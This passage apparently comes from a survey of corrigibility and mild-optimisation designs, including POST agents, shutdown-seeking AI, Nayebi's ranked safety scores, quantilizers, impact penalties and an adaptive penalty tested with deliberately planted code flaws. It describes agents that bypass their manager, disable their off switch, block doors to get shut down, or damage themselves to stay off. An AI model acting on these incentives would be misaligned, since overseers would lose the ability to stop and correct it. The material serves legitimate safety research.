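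Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the user is a problem even if the result seems better, because the values in such a table may leave out something people care about. If the user wanted to keep certain files for reasons the table doesn't capture, the assistant would have removed the user's chance to say so.

### Several agents that would each defer alone

Agrawal and colleagues show that agents that would defer when alone may stop deferring in a group. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the profit is 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager's β is 1.

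An agent on its own waits for the manager, since 0.48 is just under the limit of 0.5. Suppose the second agent is going to launch. If the first agent waits, the manager may run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. By its estimate, waiting is worth −0.18 and launching −0.10, so it launches. The second agent reasons the same way, and the only stable outcome in which neither agent chooses at random is that both bypass the manager.

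The rule applies to the amount an agent's action adds when the other agent also acts. For the first agent, launching adds 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' earnings. The agent expects this amount to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit under the rule is 0.16, well below the expected amount.

If the profits simply added up, each agent would make the same choice alongside other agents as it would alone. The company could come close to this by giving each campaign its own budget. Agrawal and colleagues report that the failure also appears with many other ways of combining the results. Their agents choose at the same time and can't communicate, and the researchers leave open whether communication would help.

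### Agents that don't compare short runs with long ones

According to Thornley's second theorem, an agent that can compare every pair of outcomes will usually prefer its run to end either early or late. Thornley proposes training agents that lack most of these comparisons. They would satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens from the start of a run to its end. For example, a POST agent whose goal is to discover facts prefers discovering four facts to discovering three in runs of the same length, but it has no preference between a short run and a long one, however many facts it discovers in each.

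If an agent found the short and long runs equally good, one extra fact in the short run would be enough to make the agent prefer it. A POST agent would still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it removes the preferences that gave the agent a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

Suppose the delivery robot could give up 0.1 units to cut its chance of an early shutdown from 5% to 1%. An ordinary agent would do so, because 0.99 × 10 − 0.1 = 9.8 is more than 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. A POST agent that works as intended compares only runs of the same length and ignores how likely each length is. Giving up the 0.1 units would leave it with −0.1 instead of 0 in a short run and 9.9 instead of 10 in a long run. Because that is worse at both lengths, it would leave the switch alone.

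Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, train agents towards this behaviour in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves around a board collecting coins. One square holds a button that makes the game last longer. They score the agent on two measures:

- Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible game length. It is the entropy of the lengths, a measure of how evenly they are spread. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a split of 90 to 10 scores 0.47.
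- Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects, as a share of the most it could have collected in a game of that length.

The training reward shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length. In a simplified version, the agent plays two rounds without remembering the first, and a perfect round earns 1, or 0.9 if it repeats the previous length. An agent that always picks the same length earns 1.9, while one that picks at random earns 1.95 on average, so training favours random choice. Agents trained with the full version scored close to the maximum on both measures. The study also extends the method to language models.

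A neutral agent in these games still postpones its shutdown about half the time, because it loses nothing by pressing the button. The designers hope it wouldn't do so if it had to give something up, but the two scores don't directly measure whether the trained behaviour carries over to situations with real losses.

### What POST agents forgo

Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better, and a POST agent can't take that into account. In his example, a game with two coins lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press it to collect both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time. If only one coin is within reach in two steps, the neutral agent collects 1.5 coins on average and the ordinary one collects 2. Both get a perfect score for usefulness, because each collects all it can in the time it has.

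The loss grows as the longer run offers more coins. If it offered 100, the neutral agent would average 50.5. With two possible lengths, the agent can lose at most half of the best result, but with ten it could lose up to nine-tenths.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will either go to jail for not paying tax or they won't, and that they would be better off keeping the money either way. This person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent chooses what is best for each possible length of its run without considering that its choice could affect the length. The hospital robot might have no reason to recharge its battery or keep away from the top of the stairs if failing to do so would only shorten its run.

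Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning. Part of the loss in usefulness is also unavoidable, because an agent that works to extend its run whenever that would help has the incentive that POST is supposed to remove. Designers could avoid much of the loss by setting the length of the run themselves. If a hospital decides that its robot runs from eight to six and staff charge it overnight, the robot has little to gain by influencing when it stops.

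### Agents that want to be shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. People control the off switch and press it once the agent has done its work, so the agent works in order to be switched off. If it escapes its restraints, it has reason to shut itself down before doing anything else.

The same goal could serve as an alarm. Designers could leave a route to the switch that only an agent with dangerous hacking skills could find. If the agent found the route, it would stop, and the designers would learn that it has those skills.

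Giving an agent the goal of being shut down reverses the usual problem, because people now have to keep it away from its own switch. The agent will look for weaknesses in that protection, and any it finds will cause a false stop. Shutdown would therefore be a dangerous goal for an aircraft's autopilot.

Soares and colleagues worried that an agent whose goal is to be shut down would manipulate people into switching it off. Suppose a hospital robot values a shutdown now at 1 and a shutdown at the end of its shift at 0.9. If it blocks the door of an operating theatre, there is a 95% chance that someone will switch it off at once. Blocking the door is therefore worth at least 0.95, which is more than waiting is worth, so the robot blocks it. Staff could refuse to reward bad behaviour with a shutdown, but then they couldn't use the switch when they most needed it. Goldstein and Robinson argue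 that designers can overcome the problem. A robot that valued early and late shutdowns equally would have less reason to block doors, though it would also have less reason to hurry with its deliveries.

An agent that wants to be off may also want to stay off. If it expects people to restart it, it has a reason to damage itself or interfere with them before it stops.

### Putting obedience ahead of the task

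A designer can also rank the agent's aims, so that it considers its task only after it has satisfied the requirements of safety. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this with five separate scores:

1. Deference is 1 if the agent waits for permission, and −1 if it acts without permission or switches itself off.
2. Switch access falls below 0 if the agent changes the chance that its off switch will work.
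3. Truthfulness is 1 if everything the agent tells people is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact falls below 0 if the agent's action changes how well a range of other goals could be achieved, compared with doing nothing.
5. Task value lies between −B and B.

The agent multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The weights must be far enough apart that no gain in the lower-ranked scores can make up for a loss of deference. If B is 10, the task has a weight of 1, and the smallest impact that counts is 0.5, then weights of 73, 50, 42 and 41 for the four safety scores satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without permission lowers the agent's total by 2 × 73 = 146. The agent could gain at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 from truthfulness, low impact and task value together, so it waits for permission.

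A fixed penalty for tampering stopped working when the task became valuable enough or detection became unlikely. Nayebi's design avoids the first problem by capping the value of the task, and the second by scoring the agent's actions whether or not anyone notices them. The drawback of the cap is that the agent treats a result worth 1,000 as if it were worth 10.

The agent also has to ask before every action. In the file-deletion game, it would always wait, scoring an average of 1 instead of 1.75, unless it could tell the user which kind of code it had written. Someone has to answer every request, and people who approve hundreds of actions a day tend to miss the few harmful ones. Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good. The proof that this agent does not do so assumes that a person will stop it whenever the evidence suggests that its action would do harm.

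A designer also cannot program scores like truthfulness exactly, so the agent would have to learn them. Nayebi proves that the chance of a safety failure is at most proportional to the agent's errors in learning and planning. The bound can still be loose, because large weights magnify small errors. If the four safety weights are ten times as large as before, an error of 0.01 in measuring deference allows a failure chance of up to 38% in a single decision.

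These designs don't help if an intruder rewrites the agent. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible altered agent, whether it will ever do something forbidden. Such a program could also solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program. Checking what an agent will do over a limited number of steps is still feasible.

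An agent that always put stop commands first would also need something like the signature check in ShutdownMod, and would have to use it.

### The six designs compared

| Design | What it assumes | What it gives up | Tried on a real model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The agent can calculate the right compensation and won't exploit the formula | Any reason for the agent to keep its switch working | No. A sound version is still an open problem |
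| Safe interruptibility | The agent learns only from experience and can't foresee a shutdown | Work lost to interruptions that the agent never learns to avoid | It applies to existing learning methods, but only simple ones |
| Off-switch game | The agent is unsure what people want, and they rarely err | People's time, and some performance if the agent is too unsure | *The Off-Switch Game* simulates only the game itself |
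| POST | Trained neutrality carries over to new situations | Whatever the agent could achieve by running for longer | Yes, on small agents in gridworlds, with an extension to language models |
| Shutdown as the only goal | People can guard the switch and resist pressure to use it | Work that the agent would have done if it hadn't reached the switch early | Goldstein and Robinson offer a philosophical argument |
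| Obedience ranked first | The task's value has a cap, the agent measures safety accurately, and someone vigilant answers its requests | Freedom to act without asking | No. Nayebi offers proofs and says they aren't a ready-made solution for current language models |

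## Designs that limit how hard a system pursues its goal

An agent that accepts being stopped can still do harm before anyone decides to stop it. A designer can reduce that risk by changing how the agent chooses, so that it passes up the best result when getting it would take extreme measures. The agent can still take any action it could before, but it becomes less likely to take dangerous ones. A quantilizer does this by picking at random from the better actions that a trusted source might take. An impact penalty does so by lowering the agent's score more for larger changes to its surroundings.

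### Picking at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, proposed the quantilizer in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that trades shares for profit regardless of whether it crashes the market. A quantilizer starts from a list of actions weighted by how likely a trusted source, such as a human trader, is to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top fraction q.

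Suppose the hospital has records of 1,000 trips by its porters. A robot that maximises speed copies the fastest trip. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 copies one of the ten fastest, chosen at random. If the fastest porter ran through a crowd and knocked someone over, the first robot copies that trip every time, while the quantilizer copies it one time in ten on average.

The general bound on harm follows in three steps:

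1. The source takes action *a* with probability D(a), and the action does harm h(a), which is never negative. The source's expected harm is H = Σ D(a)h(a).
2. The quantilizer drops everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that no action's probability can then exceed D(a)/q.
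3. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most Σ D(a)h(a)/q, which equals **H/q**.

If one of the porter's 1,000 possible trips does 1 unit of harm and the rest do none, H is 0.001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. It is 0.1 if the harmful trip is among the ten fastest, and zero otherwise. The designer can calculate this limit without knowing which trip is harmful.

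A maximiser has no such protection, because it may always take an action that the source almost never takes. Suppose the source has a one-in-a-million chance of taking an action that does 1,000 units of harm. This adds only 0.001 units to the source's expected harm, but a maximiser that favours the action does 1,000 units of harm. Carey shows that rewarding the agent for imitating people as well as for achieving its goal doesn't fix this, since the agent can still settle on a single bad action.

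### What a smaller q buys

The designer can use q to trade safety for performance. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the source, and as q approaches zero it picks the best action the source might take. This table assumes that the source's actions follow a bell curve in how well they serve the goal, and that H is 0.001. It measures performance in standard deviations above the source's average.

| q | Average performance | Most expected harm |
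|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the possible harm by ten but improves performance by less than the previous cut did. If a standard deviation of performance is worth as much as avoiding 0.05 units of harm, q = 0.1 gives the best guaranteed result of the five values. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm can score higher on the goal.

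A similar method is easy to build with a language model. The harness samples N proposals from the model and carries out the one that scores best. An action can be chosen only if it is among the N proposals, so its probability is at most N times its probability in a single proposal. If a single proposal has expected harm H, the chosen one has expected harm at most NH. But the proposals now come from the model, whose expected harm may be unknown.

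### Where the bound says little

The bound is useful only if the source's average harm, H, is low enough. If porters do 1 unit of harm on one trip in twenty, H is 0.05, and with q = 0.01 the bound is 5. That bound is useless if a trip can't do more than 1 unit of harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap in which one is rotten, but asks where a trusted heap would come from.

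Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. At 20 trips a day, a bound of 0.1 per trip allows 2 units of harm a day. The problem is worse if harm results from a combination of steps. Suppose a dangerous plan has three steps, and the source takes each independently with a probability of 1%. The source then completes the plan once in a million attempts on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make each choice up to 100 times as likely as the source does, so if it chooses each step separately, it might take all three every time. If it chose among whole plans, it would complete this one at most once in 10,000 attempts on average. But its designer would then need a trusted source of whole plans, including how to respond to whatever happens along the way.

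The derivation also assumes that actions have no hidden benefits. Suppose porters stop to help patients on the slower half of trips, doing 1 unit of good that the robot's goal ignores, and do 1 unit of harm that it also ignores on the faster half. The porters' hidden effects average zero, but a robot that copies only the faster half does 1 unit of harm per trip. Dividing zero by q still gives zero, so the calculation misses this harm. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee. In *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he argues that a fully general autonomous agent can have such effects, because its actions can have complex consequences long afterwards.

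### Three tests of quantilizers

Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks in which the score given to the agent differed from what the designer wanted:

- A car had to climb out of a valley and reach a finish line, but its score rewarded it for being further to the right. An agent trained on the score stayed on the wrong hill.
- A one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its score rewarded leaning. The trained agent leaned and fell over.
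- A pinball player had to score without trapping the ball between two bumpers. The trained agent trapped it there, where it bounced indefinitely.

The quantilizers learned only from the best-scoring recordings of people. They did better than the trained agents at what the designer wanted on all three tasks. But plain imitation did somewhat better than quantilizing on the car task and on pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. On the hopping task, only the strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat imitation. The practical benefit of quantilizing over imitation therefore looks uncertain, at least with a few hundred or a few thousand recordings to learn from.

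LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a comment in Forethought's newsletter calls training one an open problem. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers weaker optimisation unlikely to be worthwhile, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where the planning is harmless. As an alternative, it describes training agents over a short horizon. Such an agent gets no credit for what happens later, so it doesn't learn to prepare a trick that succeeds ten steps later.

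### Charging an agent for its impact

An impact penalty limits an agent without needing a trusted source. The agent maximises r − βd, where r is the reward for its task, d measures how much it has changed the world, and β sets how heavily the change counts. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) prefer this to a ban on irreversible changes because some tasks require them. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, for example. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking into a vase while crossing a room don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

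Their measure, relative reachability, counts the situations that the agent could have reached if it had done nothing but can no longer reach, or can reach less easily:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing, and the sum runs over all |S| possible situations x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get from one situation to the other and 0 if it can't.

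One test uses a small grid in which a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per move. It can push the box down into a corner, where it can never get the box out, or take a longer route and push the box to the right. Suppose the short route takes 5 moves and the long one 7, and that the agent can reach ten situations at the start. Pushing the box into the corner makes eight of them unreachable, while pushing it right makes two unreachable.

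| Route | Reward | d | Total if β = 1 | Total if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 0.8 | 44.2 | 37 |
| Push the box right | 43 | 0.2 | 42.8 | 41 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent spares the corner when 43 − 0.2β is greater than 45 − 0.8β, which happens when β is above about 3.3. If β is above 215, the agent does nothing.

A cruder penalty depends only on whether the agent can restore the starting position. The agent can't do that on either route, because even if it pushes the box right and then back again, it ends up on the other side of the box. Both routes therefore get the same penalty, and the agent takes the short one. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents with this cruder penalty always pushed the box into the corner, while agents with a relative reachability penalty took the safe route.

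### Measuring what the agent could still achieve

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose measuring impact by how well the agent could pursue other goals. Their attainable utility penalty uses a set of side goals, which can be random:

d = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on side goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the most it could achieve after doing nothing. A box stuck in a corner or a broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer actually intended. In the grid experiments, as few as five random side goals were enough.

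The formula penalizes increases as well as decreases to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If someone is about to shut the agent down, disabling the switch raises what it can achieve on almost every side goal, and a penalty on decreases alone would not count this. In a test where the agent had two steps to disable a switch before it shut down, the full design left the switch alone, while relative reachability and a version that penalized only decreases both disabled it. The full design got the best result on all five of the study's grids, and relative reachability did so on three.

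The result depended on how far ahead the agent looked. A simpler version compared disabling the switch with waiting one step. Since the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, waiting seemed to lose almost nothing. With a side goal of just staying on, and future reward discounted by 0.4% a step, the penalty for disabling the switch was 1 when it should have been about 250.

### What to compare the world with

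Every impact penalty needs a baseline, the situation with which the agent compares the result of its action. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines and found that a poorly chosen one can reward strange behaviour.

| Baseline | Example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent takes a dish off a sushi conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back so that it breaks |
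| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | A car on a winding road would crash if the agent did nothing, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty |

In the vase example, the agent saves the vase and then undoes the rescue. The vase would have broken without the agent, so every step with it intact counts as a deviation. If the penalty is 3 per step and 15 steps remain, the agent can avoid up to 45 in penalties by putting the vase back where it will break. Comparing each action with skipping only that action removes this incentive, because the agent is penalized just once for saving the vase. This baseline did best in the paper's grid experiments, although the paper doesn't claim that it solves the problem.

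Krakovna and colleagues picked the best β for each test from eight values between 0.1 and 300, using a measure of safe performance that the agent couldn't see. A designer outside the laboratory may have no such measure. Krakovna and colleagues' exact method also compares every pair of situations, so a world with 1,000 situations needs a million comparisons.

### A larger test in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder set of tests based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread by simple rules. Its first agents earned high rewards but badly damaged their surroundings. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained agents on these tests with an attainable utility penalty based on one automatically generated side goal. They measured side effects by how much an agent disturbed green cells, which did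 not affect its reward. The table compares these agents with similar ones trained without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The penalty made some agents better at their task, possibly because it helped them learn faster. These agents, like those trained to use less authority, still had room to improve using the actions available to them.

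The results come mostly from levels the agents had trained on. The agents' behavior also depended strongly on the weight of the penalty. Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and above 0.5 it stopped moving. In the earlier grids, an agent with a weight above 1 never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the game and made every side goal impossible.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

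Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the idea to language models and let the weight change with experience. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, score each action the agent proposes and also score a cautious fallback. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores. After each action, the system updates the weight λ:

λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α)

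Here ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the harm rate the operator will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, which keeps the harm rate near one in twenty.

The researchers tested the design on 300 programming faults. An agent wrote three repairs for each fault, with different amounts of effort, and the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in about half of the most thorough ones. Ten copies of a weaker model scored the repairs. The least thorough repair, which never had a planted flaw, was the fallback.

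| Accepted harm rate | Flawed repairs chosen | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback every time | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The operator can now set the harm rate directly instead of guessing a weight. With the rate set at 5%, though, the system repaired less than half as many faults as the unpenalised agent. That comparison overstates the unpenalised agent's advantage, because a repair could pass the tests and still contain a planted flaw. In a text-based adventure game, by contrast, the reward stayed about the same when a 15% target reduced violations of the game's ethical rules from 21.5% to 12.7%.

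The method requires feedback on whether each action did harm, which was easy to provide here because the researchers had planted the flaws. The update rule also keeps relaxing the penalty until harm occurs again. That may be acceptable for small mistakes that people can reverse, but Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### Useful work with large effects

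An impact penalty works best when doing the job has little impact. Suppose a job is worth 10 and has an impact of 0.8, and a careless shortcut adds 2 to the reward and 0.1 to the impact. The agent avoids the shortcut only if the penalty's weight, β, is above 20, but the careful version of the job is worth doing only if β is below 12.5. No weight meets both conditions, so the agent either takes the shortcut when β is low or does nothing when β is high.

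Penalizing impact is a serious problem for ambitious tasks, because their intended effects are large. A cure for a disease would change what millions of people could do, far more than most accidents would. Penalizing increases in what the agent can achieve protects the off switch, but it makes the problem worse, because a new tool or a repaired machine also counts as an impact. The designer could exempt the intended effects, but listing them for a complex job is close to the problem the penalty was supposed to avoid.

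### Work handed to another system

An agent could also act through another system. Suppose it starts a second program that will delete files the next day. If the agent compares its action with doing nothing over only the next nine steps, as the planning agents in *Conservative Agency* did, the deletion happens too late to add to the penalty. By the next day, the second program is part of the baseline, since it would delete the files even if the first agent did nothing. Looking further ahead would solve this problem only if the agent could predict what the second program would do.

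MIRI notes that a quantilizer is unlikely to delegate to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre for its source. But if a programmer starts several AI agents every morning, a quantilizer that learned from that programmer's records might do the same.
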